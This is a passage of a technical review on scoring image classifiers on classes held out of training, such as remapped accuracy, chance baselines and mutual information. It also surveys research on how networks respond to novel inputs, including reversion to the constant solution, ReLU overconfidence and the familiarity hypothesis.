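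The researchers revised the WordNet hierarchy by hand. They deleted categories that say nothing about appearance and gave new parents to the classes this left without one. They also added or removed intermediate levels until categories of similar breadth were at the same depth, so that "dog" was at the same level as "cat" and "flower". They dropped some ImageNet classes that didn't fit anywhere. Every category in the revised hierarchy has a single parent, and people sorted pictures into its superclasses more accurately than into WordNet's.

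Some odd groupings remain. "Footwear" includes knee pads and the maillot, a kind of swimsuit. "Accessories" now includes umbrellas, together with socks and running shoes. "Craft" includes airliners along with catamarans and container ships, which matters for airplanes in CIFAR-10.

### Truck, deer and airplane

Suppose an experimenter holds out trucks, deer and airplanes one at a time, leaving the other nine CIFAR-10 labels available each time. Yang and colleagues held out the same three classes. The table shows the target each method would probably give. The entries for people and for the reference classifier are expectations, not measurements.

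| Method | Truck | Deer | Airplane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimenter's judgement | automobile | horse | bird or ship |
| Shared superclass | automobile | horse | ship |
| Nearest picture, pixel space | varies with colours and layout | varies, perhaps often another animal on grass | varies, perhaps often a bird or ship against blue |
| Nearest picture, feature space | varies, probably often automobile | varies among the animals | varies, probably bird or ship |
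| People's choices | automobile | mostly horse, some dog | split between bird and ship |
| Reference classifier's second choice | automobile | horse, or another animal with a similar background | bird or ship |

Trucks are easy to match, although the pixel-space method may disagree with the others. For deer, the methods mostly agree on the class but could disagree about individual pictures, since a close-up of a deer's face may look more like a dog than a horse. For airplanes, they disagree about the whole class. An airplane is shaped like a bird but used for transport like a ship, and both birds and ships often appear against blue backgrounds. If the experimenter follows the taxonomy and chooses "ship" as the correct answer, a classifier that labels every airplane "bird" will score zero, although many people would find its answers reasonable.

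The experimenter can handle such a class honestly by accepting either label, provided they say so in advance, or by reporting the score separately for each method of choosing the label. If a network scores 70% under one method and 20% under another, the difference is itself a finding, and publishing only the higher score would be misleading.

Some classes have no good match. Once frogs are missing from CIFAR-10, the remaining animals are birds and mammals, and none is easy to defend as the right answer. The unlearning experiments had similar problems with willow trees, which had several acceptable answers, and people, which had none. One solution is to exclude such classes before training, as Santurkar and colleagues did with the classes that fitted nowhere. If people choose the labels, the experimenter could also set a threshold in advance, such as keeping a class only if more than half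 the participants pick the same label.

If experimenters exclude unseen classes that don't resemble a known one, the score describes only the classes that do. An experimenter who drops 40 of 100 candidate classes should report those 40. They can still test the classifier on pictures from those classes, using measures that don't need a target.

### Remapped accuracy and chance

The measures are easiest to compare on an example. Suppose the experimenter removes both trucks and deer from CIFAR-10, which leaves eight known labels, and fixes "automobile" for trucks and "horse" for deer. There are 6,000 pictures of each. Four classifiers take the test:

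- Model A labels 70% of trucks "automobile" and 60% of deer "horse".
- Model B labels every picture "automobile".
- Model C chooses one of the eight labels at random for each picture.
- Model D labels 90% of trucks "ship" and 90% of deer "bird".

To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume A and D spread the rest of their answers for each class evenly over the other seven labels.

With $\hat{y}_j$ for the label that the classifier gives to picture $j$ and $m_j$ for the target, remapped accuracy over $n$ pictures is

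$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_j = m_j]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Model A scores 65%, B 50%, C 12.5% and D 1.4%.

It is tempting to compare these with $1/K$, the score from guessing evenly among $K$ labels, which is 12.5% here. By that standard B is four times better than chance, although it never uses the picture. A better baseline is the score that would remain if someone shuffled the classifier's answers among the pictures. Let $p_k$ be the share of pictures that the classifier labels $k$, and $q_k$ the share of pictures whose target is $k$. Then

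$$\text{chance} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k q_k$$

In the example, $q$ is 0.5 for "automobile", 0.5 for "horse" and zero for the other labels. Model B has $p = 1$ for "automobile", so its chance level is 50%, the same as its score. Model A labels 37.9% of all pictures "automobile" and 32.1% "horse", so its chance level is 35%, 30 points below its score. The formula reduces to $1/K$ if either the answers or the targets are evenly spread over all the labels, as model C's answers are.

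The test needs at least two held-out classes with different targets, because with only one target the formula gives every classifier a chance level equal to its score. If the experimenter counted only the trucks, whose target is "automobile", both numbers would be the share of trucks that get that label, which is 100% for B and 70% for A.

Ideally, the same network should be tested on both unseen classes. If the experimenter removes one class at a time and retrains, one network could default to "automobile" when trucks are missing and the next could default to "horse" when deer are missing. Together they would get a perfect score without using the pictures. One check is how often each network gives the target label to pictures of other known classes. If a network labels 70% of trucks "automobile" but only 2% of ships and horses, a default does not explain the result.

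The nearest-picture method partly avoids the problem because pictures of the same class can have different targets. The chance formula then works even for one held-out class. Yang and colleagues instead tested whether the labels were evenly distributed, and found that they were unevenly distributed for every network. That rules out a classifier like C, but B would easily pass the same test.

### Comparing with accuracy on known classes

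Santurkar and colleagues calculate relative accuracy by dividing accuracy on the unfamiliar pictures (the target data) by accuracy on ordinary test pictures (the source data). They use this ratio because some training methods, such as adversarial training, can lower ordinary accuracy, and they want to know how much of that accuracy remains on the target data. For remapping, the numerator is remapped accuracy. If model A scores 90% on ordinary pictures of the eight known classes and 65% on the unfamiliar pictures after remapping, its relative accuracy is $65/90$, or 0.72.

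Relative accuracy can be badly misleading. Model C scores 12.5% on both known and unseen classes, so its relative accuracy is 1. Model B also scores 12.5% on known classes if the eight classes are equally common, but it scores 50% on unseen ones, so its relative accuracy is 4. A network that scored 60% on known classes and 45% on unseen ones would have a relative accuracy of 0.75, higher than A's, despite doing worse than A on both. Reports of relative accuracy should therefore include both accuracies.

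### Partial credit

Remapped accuracy treats "ship" and "frog" as equally wrong for a truck, whereas taxonomic distance gives partial credit for closer answers. Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *Making Better Mistakes*, measure the severity of a mistake by the height of the lowest common ancestor, the smallest category that contains both the correct class and the predicted one. A simple tree for the example could pair automobile with truck, airplane with ship, deer with horse, and cat with dog, all at height 1. "Vehicle" and "mammal" would be at height 2, "animal" at height 3 and "thing" at height 4. The distance from a truck would then be 1 for "automobile", 2 for "ship" and 4 for "frog".

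An experimenter can measure this distance from the unseen class itself, without choosing a target label. The tree then determines which labels count as close, so any defects in it affect the score. In the example, the lowest possible average is 1 instead of 0, because neither unseen class has its own label.

Early ImageNet competitions reported a hierarchical error of this kind. The organisers dropped it after finding that it ranked the entries in the same order as ordinary accuracy. Bertinetto and colleagues argue that this was a mistake, because networks have since become much more accurate but their remaining errors are about as severe as before. *LCA-on-the-Line* (2024) used the same distance, measured on ordinary ImageNet pictures, to predict accuracy on pictures from shifted distributions.

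With known classes, researchers commonly average the distance over mistakes only. *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (2021) shows that a network can lower this average by making additional mild mistakes. This problem doesn't arise with unseen classes, because every answer is a mistake and the average covers every picture. But the average still depends on the shape of the tree. *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* (2022) notes that skewed hierarchies produce larger values, so distances from different datasets are not comparable.

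*Fine-Grained ImageNet Classification in the Wild* (Lymperaiou, Thomas and Stamou, 2023) uses three other similarity scores based on WordNet. Path similarity is based on the shortest route between two categories. Leacock-Chodorow similarity, $-\log(\text{path}/2d)$, adjusts the route for the depth $d$ of the hierarchy. Wu-Palmer similarity takes account of how deep the two categories and their common ancestor are. A simpler measure is the share of mistakes in which the network chooses a sibling, a class with the same immediate parent, but it needs enough mistakes to be meaningful. One network in the study had a sibling share of 100% on Siamese cats, but it made only two errors on 50 pictures (96% accuracy).

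### Scoring the whole output

Two networks can give the same top label with very different confidence. Log loss takes this into account by applying the usual training loss to the target:

$$\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \ln p(m_j \mid x_j)$$

where $p(m_j \mid x_j)$ is the softmax value for the target. A network that gives all eight labels equal probability has a log loss of $\ln 8$, or 2.08. Suppose model B always gives "automobile" 0.93 and each of the other labels 0.01. Its loss is 0.07 on trucks and 4.61 on deer, with an average of 2.34, so it does worse than the even spread.

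Log loss can reveal differences that accuracy misses. When Peterson and colleagues trained networks on the full distribution of people's answers instead of single labels, accuracy on ImageNet-Far rose only from 49.4% to 51.4%, but log loss fell from 2.9 to 1.8. Giving all ten labels equal probability would have scored 2.30. The networks trained on single labels did worse than that, even though their top label matched the target nearly half the time, because they were too confident when it didn't.

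It isn't clear that a classifier should be confident that a truck is an automobile. If one network gives every truck a probability of 0.99 for "automobile" and another gives 0.40, with the rest spread thinly over other labels, both have a remapped accuracy of 100%. Log loss favours the first, at 0.01 against 0.92, although the second network's lower confidence is a better warning that the object is unusual. Favouring low log loss against a remapped label therefore works against any system that relies on low confidence to detect unfamiliar objects.

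A softer target reduces this conflict. Bertinetto and colleagues train networks on labels that spread probability according to taxonomic distance, and the same formula can be used for scoring. For unseen class $u$ and known label $k$, the target value is

$$t_k = \frac{e^{-\beta d(k,u)}}{\sum_{l} e^{-\beta d(l,u)}}$$

where $d$ is the height of the lowest common ancestor divided by the height of the tree, and $\beta$ controls how sharply the values fall. With the simple tree above and $\beta = 10$, the target for a truck is about 0.86 for "automobile", 0.07 each for "ship" and "airplane", and almost nothing for the animals. A very large $\beta$ brings back ordinary log loss, and a very small one makes all the labels nearly equal. The spread of people's choices can serve as a target in the same way.

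Kotyan and colleagues use two other measures of the whole output. One, the Amalgam Metric, compares the tested network with the reference classifier. For each known label, it sums each network's softmax outputs over all the pictures of the unseen class and takes the absolute difference between the two sums. The score is the average of these differences, and lower is better. Because the metric compares sums, a network could reverse the reference's answers on half the pictures and still get a perfect score if the totals matched.

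Their Davies-Bouldin Metric needs no target. With $z_j$ for the softmax output on picture $j$ and $G$ for the average output over the class, it is

$$\text{DBM} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \lVert z_j - G \rVert^2}$$

A low value means that the network gives similar outputs for all pictures of the unseen class, which Kotyan and colleagues interpret as a sign of good features. But a network that gives the same output for every picture also has a value of zero, the best possible. A low value is good evidence of good features only if the outputs for different unseen classes form different clusters.

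### Information without the expected label

Mutual information measures whether the classifier's answers distinguish the unseen classes from one another. Let $U$ be the unseen class of a picture and $L$ the label that the classifier gives it. With $H$ for entropy,

$$I(U; L) = H(L) - H(L \mid U)$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the label before the class is known, and the second is the average uncertainty that remains afterward. Mukhoti and colleagues used the same formula to measure disagreement between networks, with networks in place of unseen classes. For two equally common classes, its value ranges from zero to $\ln 2$, or 0.69. It reaches the maximum if you can always tell from the label whether the picture shows a truck or a deer.

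| Model | Accuracy, trucks only | Accuracy, both classes | Chance level, both classes | Average taxonomic distance | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 65% | 35% | 1.79 | 0.31 |
| B | 100% | 50% | 50% | 2.50 | 0 |
| C | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 3.00 | 0 |
| D | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 2.56 | 0.56 |

Model D gives the most information about the picture, but its remapped accuracy is close to zero and exactly at chance. Someone who knew how it mislabels pictures could read "ship" as "truck" and "bird" as "deer" and would usually be right. A low remapped accuracy therefore doesn't show that a network's outputs are noise. Taxonomic distance doesn't reliably show how informative the outputs are either, since it ranks D slightly below B, which ignores the picture.

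Mutual information has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't measure whether the chosen label is sensible. D, for example, may be separating pictures with grey backgrounds from those with green ones. With few pictures, random unevenness also pushes the estimate above zero, so the experimenter should compare it with the value after shuffling the answers. Reporting both remapped accuracy and mutual information would distinguish all four models. B and C both have zero mutual information and score exactly at chance, but B has higher accuracy because its one label is the target for half the pictures.

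### Choosing the mapping afterwards

Suppose the experimenter instead looks at the outputs first and takes each class's most frequent label as its target. Model D's targets become "ship" and "bird", and its score rises from 1.4% to 90%. Model B, which ignores the picture, gets "automobile" as the target for both classes and now ranks first with 100%. Model A, which gives the most sensible answers, stays at 65% and ranks third.

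This is circular, because the classifier's behaviour defines the standard for judging it. The score still measures how consistently the classifier labels each class, but it no longer shows whether the labels are sensible. Choosing the target from half the trucks and scoring the other half doesn't fix this. Such a split normally prevents overfitting, but D labels 90% of trucks "ship" in both halves, so it would still score 90%.

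The circularity can be less obvious. An experimenter may choose trucks as the unseen class because earlier work showed that networks confuse them with automobiles. "Automobile" is still a defensible target, but the score is then weak evidence about unseen classes in general. The second-choice method has a similar problem if the reference classifier has the same design and training pictures as the tested one. The two are then likely to make the same mistakes, so a high score may show only that similar networks behave similarly.

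It is safest to choose the held-out classes and their targets before training anything, from a source that doesn't involve the tested network, and to publish the list. An experimenter who has already seen the network's confusions can ask people who haven't seen them to choose the targets. They can also develop the method on the first dataset and test it on a second.

### Why more pictures hardly help

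With 6,000 trucks, the share labeled "automobile" has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, so the test precisely measures one network's response to CIFAR-10 trucks. But most readers want to know how classifiers respond to unseen classes in general, and a truck test is only one observation of that. The truck pictures share a target label, a typical background and a set of similar known classes, so if the target label is questionable, all 6,000 results are too.

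Suppose the true accuracy varies between classes with a standard deviation of $\sigma_b$, and the experimenter holds out $h$ classes with $r$ pictures each. Treating the classes as a random sample, the standard error of the average accuracy is roughly

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{h} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{h r}}$$

where $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance within a class, at most 0.25. More pictures reduce only the second term. With three classes, $\sigma_b$ of 25 points and 100 pictures per class, the standard error is 14.7 points. Raising the number of pictures per class to 6,000 lowers it to 14.4. Thirty classes with 100 pictures each would bring it down to 4.7, with a sixth as many pictures in total.

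Results can vary widely between classes. In Yang and colleagues' pixel-space test, ordinary networks matched the target for 36% of airplanes, 22% of deer and 15% of trucks, an average of 24%. If these three classes were a random sample of possible classes, the 95% confidence interval for the average would extend about 26 points either way and include zero. Retraining adds further variation, because networks with different random starting points can respond differently to the same class.

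Comparisons between training methods can be more precise, because the experimenter can test both methods on the same classes and measure the difference within each class. Even so, three classes provide little evidence. If two methods were equally good, a given method would still win on all three classes by chance one time in eight, but it would win on ten out of ten only one time in 1,024.

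## Whether networks give uninformative outputs for novel inputs

Very different outputs can lead to a low remapped accuracy. People call at least four of them "brittle", but at least one of these keeps the information in the picture. The examples in the table assume the nine CIFAR-10 labels left after removing trucks.

| Output | What the trucks receive | Top confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | the same nine values for every truck and every other unfamiliar picture | 0.11 if the values are equal |
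| Random scatter | "bird" for one truck, "ship" for the next, "frog" for a third, without any pattern | high or low |
| Confident but unrelated label | "frog" for nearly every truck | 0.95 |
| Low confidence, similar label first | 0.20 for "automobile" and 0.10 for each of the other eight | 0.20 |

A constant output carries no information about the picture. With scatter, each answer depends on some detail of the pixels, but the answers carry no information about the class. The confident unrelated label can still be informative if it is consistent, as with model D. The last output would score 100% in a remapping test, but someone who looked only at its confidence could easily mistake it for the constant output. This confusion matters for nearly all the evidence, because most research on novel inputs measures confidence or something close to it.

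### Reversion to the optimal constant solution

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, argue that networks tend towards the constant. As inputs with many dimensions, such as photographs, become less like the training data, the network's outputs approach a fixed value. That value is usually close to the optimal constant solution, the best single output for a network that has to ignore its input. For training labels $y_1, \dots, y_N$ and loss $\ell$ it is

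$$f^* = \arg\min_{f} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(f, y_i)$$

The constant output that minimizes training loss does not depend on the input image. With cross-entropy, it gives each label a probability equal to that label's frequency in the training set. If trucks are left out of CIFAR-10, each of the nine remaining labels gets a probability of about 0.11. With squared error, the best constant output is the average target value.

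The solution depends on the training set. If half the training pictures showed automobiles, the solution would give "automobile" a probability of 0.5. A network that reverted to it completely would then label every unfamiliar picture "automobile", as model B does.

To test the hypothesis, Kang and colleagues measured how far the evaluation data had shifted from the training data. They passed training pictures and evaluation pictures through a separate network, a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, and fitted a linear classifier to its features to tell the two sets apart. The shift score is the average probability this classifier gives that an evaluation picture belongs to the evaluation set. It is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly.

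For the distance between the outputs and the constant they used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. With $p_k(x_i)$ for the softmax value of label $k$ on picture $x_i$, and $c_k$ for its value in the optimal constant solution, the distance is

$$D = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{k} p_k(x_i) \, \ln \frac{p_k(x_i)}{c_k}$$

When all labels are equally common, this equals the maximum possible entropy minus the average entropy of the outputs. For nine labels, it ranges from zero, when every output spreads probability evenly across the labels, to $\ln 9$ (about 2.20), when every output gives all the probability to one label.

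They trained networks on eight datasets and evaluated them on shifted versions:

- CIFAR-10, with added corruptions such as noise;
- 200 ImageNet classes, shown as sketches and as artistic renditions;
- product photographs of household objects, replaced by clip art, artworks and ordinary photographs;
- two of the BREEDS benchmarks, where the test pictures show new subclasses of the known classes;
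- Amazon reviews from new users;
- skin images from patients in other countries;
- photographs of faces, with blur.

Across these datasets, the distance to the constant fell as the shift score rose. The trend held for convolutional networks and transformers, and for three loss functions.

The researchers did not remove a whole class in any of these tests. They define their setting as covariate shift, which excludes cases like a truck shown to a network with no "truck" label. The new subclasses in BREEDS come closest, but each still has a correct label. The Amazon reviews also have a selection problem, because the researchers enlarged the shift by keeping only the reviews that the network had misclassified. Networks are usually less confident when they are wrong, so this choice would bring the outputs closer to the constant even if the reviews were not unusual.

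The shift score would also be hard to use on a held-out class. Kang and colleagues note that a subset of the training data with one kind of feature gets a high score when used as an evaluation set, even though the network handles it well. A batch of only ordinary automobiles would be such a subset. Trucks and automobiles would probably both score near 1 against the full training set, although only the trucks are new.

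The more serious limitation is that the KL distance only separates confident outputs from unconfident ones. In the table of four outputs, the constant has a distance of zero and the output that ranks "automobile" first has a distance of 0.03. Confident scatter and the confident "frog" both have a distance of 1.89 if their top value is 0.95. Kang and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that shifted pictures don't usually produce confident scatter, but much weaker evidence that the outputs stop depending on the picture.

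### Smaller scores with the same ranking

An output can approach the constant without losing its ranking. In the first example, the fire truck had scores of 4, 2 and 0 for automobile, ship and airplane. Halving them gives 2, 1 and 0, whose exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. These add up to 11.11, so the probability for "automobile" falls from 0.87 to 0.67.

| Scores | Automobile | Ship | Airplane | Distance from the constant |
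|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.66 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |

When the scores shrink to a tenth of their original size, the output has moved 98% of the way to the constant, but "automobile" still ranks first and "ship" second. If every truck's scores shrank this way, remapped accuracy would not change.

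In a real network the ranking eventually fails, because each score includes a bias, a constant learned in training and added regardless of the picture. Suppose the picture contributes 4 to "automobile", 2 to "ship" and 0 to a third class, and the biases are 0, 0.3 and 0. If the picture's contribution shrinks to a fraction $s$ of its original size, the scores are $4s$, $2s + 0.3$ and 0. "Automobile" stays ahead until $s$ falls to 0.15. Below that the network answers "ship", as it would for any other picture with an equally weak contribution. The answer becomes constant only when the picture's contribution has almost vanished.

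Kang and colleagues recognise that smaller scores alone could explain their results for classifiers. They argue against this explanation using networks that predict a number together with its uncertainty. These networks predicted greater uncertainty as the inputs shifted, whereas a general shrinking of the outputs would have reduced it. That supports reversion to the constant as a general pattern, but it doesn't show that a classifier's ranking of the labels disappears.

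### Why the picture's contribution shrinks

Each layer of a network multiplies the features it receives, $\phi$, by a matrix of weights $W$, adds biases $b$, and applies a simple function to the result. Only the product $W\phi$ depends on the picture, and its size depends on the length of $\phi$ and on whether $\phi$ points in a direction to which the weights respond. For example, if a layer has a single row of weights, $(1, 0)$, a known picture with features $(3, 0)$ gives a product of 3. A novel picture with features $(1, 2.8)$ gives a product of only 1, although its feature vector is almost as long.

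Kang and colleagues propose that the signal from a novel picture weakens in this way at one layer after another, until the biases largely determine the output. They checked three parts of this explanation, using a small network on rotated handwritten digits and a ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 pictures with added noise. In the later layers, the average squared size of $W\phi$ fell as the shift increased, and so did the share of the features that lay along the main directions of the weights. They also calculated the network's output with the features at one of its last layers set to zero, so that only the biases remained, and it was close to the optimal constant solution. A larger network trained on ImageNet showed the same pattern, as did networks with and without normalisation layers, which rescale the features between steps.

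*Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) gives some support for the role of the biases. It reports that bias terms drive networks towards the constant solution early in training, which helps explain how the biases come to encode label frequencies. However, the paper is about how networks learn, not how they respond to novel pictures.

Kang and colleagues also prove a theorem for a simplified case, a two-class network with no biases and with ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero. The theorem assumes an exponential loss and gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and that some smaller network already fits the training data with a margin. Training then gives a deeper and wider network weights that respond almost entirely to a single direction at each layer. If the features of a novel input have almost no component in that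 direction at even one layer, the final output is small.

The theorem assumes that novel inputs lack this component. Kang and colleagues hypothesise that they do, because training never optimised the network for such inputs. This is plausible for static but less so for a truck, whose wheels and windows may well produce features along the directions that identify automobiles. A separate result covers networks with a bias in the last layer. The value of the bias depends only on the training examples closest to the decision boundary, and it matches the optimal constant solution only if those examples have the same mix of labels as the whole training set.

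Two later theoretical papers reach similar conclusions under strong conditions. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025), which studies networks that learn tasks one after another, finds that late in training the average features of an unfamiliar class shrink to zero and the average output becomes maximally uncertain. The proof counts a class as out-of-distribution only when its features are orthogonal to those of the known classes, meaning that they share no direction, so a truck that shares features with automobiles would not qualify. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) proves that one kind of model for tables of data gives the same prediction for every sufficiently distant query, and describes this as the limit of a trend, not as the result of a particular experiment. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published replication of Kang and colleagues' image experiments, or version of them with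 whole classes removed.

None of these results shows the direction of the remaining contribution. A truck's features could become half as long and favour either "automobile" or "frog". Some detectors treat length and direction separately. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes one, by Liu and colleagues, that scores a picture by how well its features align with the weights of the predicted class and then adds a term for the features' length.

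### When novel inputs move outputs away from the constant

Kang and colleagues report two exceptions in an appendix. In one, they altered handwritten digits with an adversarial attack, which makes the small, deliberate changes that adversarial training is meant to resist. The linear classifier could tell the altered digits from the originals, so the data had shifted, but the outputs moved further from the constant. The features were also larger than those of ordinary digits at every layer. Both results probably occurred because the attack searches for changes that align with the network's weights.

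In the other, a network estimated people's ages from photographs. Blurring the faces brought its outputs closer to the constant, but adding impulse noise, which scatters random bright and dark pixels, moved them further from it. The network predicted higher ages for noisier faces. Kang and colleagues are not certain why, but suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

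In both exceptions, the change to the picture adds features that the network uses, whereas blur mostly removes them. So the direction of the effect seems to depend less on how unusual a picture is than on whether it still contains, or appears to contain, those features. This is a reason to expect large differences between unseen classes in a remapping test. A class with no familiar parts should produce weak scores, but one that happens to trigger a shortcut could produce strong scores for an unrelated label.

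### High confidence far from the data

An earlier result seems to contradict this. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that ordinary ReLU networks become arbitrarily confident as inputs move far enough from the training data.

Their proof relies on the geometry of ReLU networks. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score is a fixed weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. Now take a picture $x$ and multiply all its pixel values by a growing number $\alpha$. Because there are finitely many regions and each is convex, the scaled picture eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There, the score for label $k$ is

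$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha \, (v_k \cdot x) + a_k$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are the weights and the constant for that region. The gaps between scores now grow in proportion to $\alpha$. In the fire truck example, doubling the scores from 4, 2, 0 to 8, 4, 0 raises the top confidence from 0.87 to 0.98, and doubling them again raises it above 0.999. The theorem states that for almost every starting picture, the confidence in some label approaches 1. Its only condition is that no region gives two labels identical weights, which is very likely to hold for a normally trained network.

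Both results can hold because they use different meanings of "far". Hein and colleagues move away from the data by multiplying the pixel values, which makes the features grow, while Kang and colleagues make pictures harder to recognise, which usually makes the features shrink. Real pictures can't move far in the first sense because their pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. As Hein and colleagues point out, their theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to images.

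Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, also argue that the two findings are compatible, partly because softmax outputs can't diverge and normalisation layers keep the features bounded. This doesn't quite resolve the conflict, because Hein and colleagues' theorem only needs softmax values to approach 1, and Kang and colleagues found the same shrinking features in networks without normalisation. The limited range of pixel values and the different kinds of shift seem to be the better explanation.

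Hein and colleagues measured how much they had to scale up random noise before a network trained on CIFAR-10 classified it with 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 8.1, which pushes most pixels beyond the range of a valid image. But when they clipped the scaled noise back into that range, the network still gave 99.9% of the images a confidence above 95%. So a network can be highly confident about valid images that don't look like anything, although a camera would hardly ever take such an image.

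Their measurements on less extreme pictures are more useful for remapping. The table shows the same CIFAR-10 network's average top confidence on each set of pictures, alongside that of a network they trained to be uncertain about noise. The AUROC column shows how well the ordinary network's confidence separates each set from CIFAR-10 test pictures.

| Pictures | Ordinary network | AUROC, ordinary network | Network trained to be uncertain about noise |
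|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test pictures | 0.949 | – | 0.948 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 85.0% | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 85.6% | 0.764 |
| ImageNet, without classes similar to CIFAR-10's | 0.757 | 85.8% | 0.744 |
| Classrooms | 0.738 | 87.2% | 0.745 |
| Smoothed noise | 0.825 | 82.7% | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 3.5% | 0.112 |

The constant output for this network would give every label 0.10. Its average top confidence on pictures from unseen classes was between 0.74 and 0.80, so its outputs had moved only a small part of the way toward that constant. It was also more confident about noise than about CIFAR-100 pictures, which doesn't fit a simple rule that outputs get closer to the constant as pictures get less like the training data. The digit network from the same experiments fit that rule better, with a confidence of 0.82 on handwritten letters, 0.65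 on clothing and 0.46 on noise.

The last column shows that training can make a network's output almost constant for noise without changing how it responds to similar classes. The method adds noise pictures to the training set, searches near each one for the version that produces the highest confidence, and penalises that confidence. Confidence on noise fell from 0.825 to the minimum of 0.100, but on CIFAR-100 it stayed at 0.764. The theorem still applies after this training, and a median scaling factor of 45.3 was enough to restore 99.9% confidence. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) avoids this result by adding an extra class whose probability comes to dominate far from the training data.

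### Confidence as a sign of novelty

In 2016, Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel showed that a classifier's top softmax value tends to be lower for pictures unlike the training data, and proposed using that value as a baseline for detecting such pictures. This baseline is the "softmax confidence" that the newer detectors in the ImageNet-OOD experiments barely improved on.

The baseline works if novel pictures get lower confidence than known ones, even if both get high confidence. Average confidence was 0.764 for CIFAR-100 pictures and 0.949 for known ones, which was enough for an AUROC of 85.6%. A network can therefore get a good detection score while still ranking the similar label first, so the score doesn't imply that its outputs for novel pictures are close to constant.

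*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) examines why softmax confidence, though a simple measure, detects novel inputs as well as it does, with AUROCs between 75% and 99% across datasets and network designs. When inputs have only a few dimensions, novel data often falls into the high-confidence regions that Hein and colleagues describe. Deep networks do better, partly because they filter their inputs for features relevant to the task, so pictures without those features tend to produce low-confidence outputs.

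### The familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, develop this idea and test it on classes missing from training. They propose that a classifier detects the absence of familiar features in a novel picture rather than recognising anything new. Their main measure is the highest raw score before softmax, because each familiar feature in the picture adds to the score of the classes that use it. The raw score also keeps the overall level of the scores, which softmax discards, as the example with −96, −98 and −100 showed.

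Researchers trained a network on six of the CIFAR-10 classes and showed it pictures from all ten. On average, about ten features exceeded a fixed activation threshold for a picture from a known class, compared with about six for a picture from an unseen class. The unseen classes also lay near the centre of the feature space, while training had moved the known classes outwards into separate clusters.

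Dietterich and Guyer used blurring to test whether the missing features belonged to the object or to the background. They trained a classifier on eight classes, including bicycle, dog and train, and held out seven, including motorbike, cat and bus. They then blurred only the object in each known-class picture and recorded which features changed, since a feature that weakens when the object is blurred responds to the object.

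The unseen picture with the lowest top score was about 7.5 points below the average for known pictures. When each feature's contribution was compared with its average in known pictures, 6.2 of those points came from features that normally respond to the object and count in favour of the class. Another 1.1 came from features that a known object would normally suppress. Over all 857 unseen pictures, the features that count in favour of the class accounted for nearly all the variation in the score. In the unseen pictures with the highest scores, these features contributed more than they do in an average known picture.

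The hypothesis also led to three predictions, which the experiments supported:

- The top score should detect unseen classes better than distance from the known classes in feature space. On CIFAR-10 it had an AUROC of 88.3%, against 59.7% for a standard distance measure. Ordinary softmax confidence came close to the top score, at 87.8%.
- Hiding a known object should make it look novel. Blurring the known objects lowered the AUROC from 67.1% to 54.0%.
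- Training on additional classes should help, because it produces more specific features. With ten known classes from CIFAR-100, adding 80 others to the training set raised the AUROC from 75.7% to 88.6%.

Other experiments fit the hypothesis too. *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) reports that unfamiliar pictures are harder to detect when they share more features with the training data. For a digit classifier, characters from other alphabets are harder to detect than noise. The same reliance on familiar features causes predictable failures. Dietterich and Guyer expect a detector to miss a novel object next to a familiar one, and *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) argues that detectors will consistently miss anomalies whose features the network never learned to represent.

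The result of remapping depends on which familiar features remain. If the six features that a truck activates respond to wheels and windscreens, the truck should get a weaker version of an automobile's scores, with "automobile" still scoring highest. If they respond to grey backgrounds, the top label could be almost any known class. Dietterich and Guyer measured how much familiar evidence was left, but not which known label it favoured. Their held-out classes would have suited a test of this, since motorbikes resemble bicycles and cats resemble dogs.

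The loss of features is also smaller for unseen classes that resemble known ones. *GEODE* (2026) reports that in an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the feature lengths of CIFAR-100 pictures largely overlap with those of CIFAR-10 pictures, and that separating them clearly takes special training. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for the most extreme cases, in which a network mistakes a novel class for a very similar known one with high confidence. As with the fur seals and donuts in NINCO, a remapping test could still count such answers as correct.

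## Experiments that hold out whole classes

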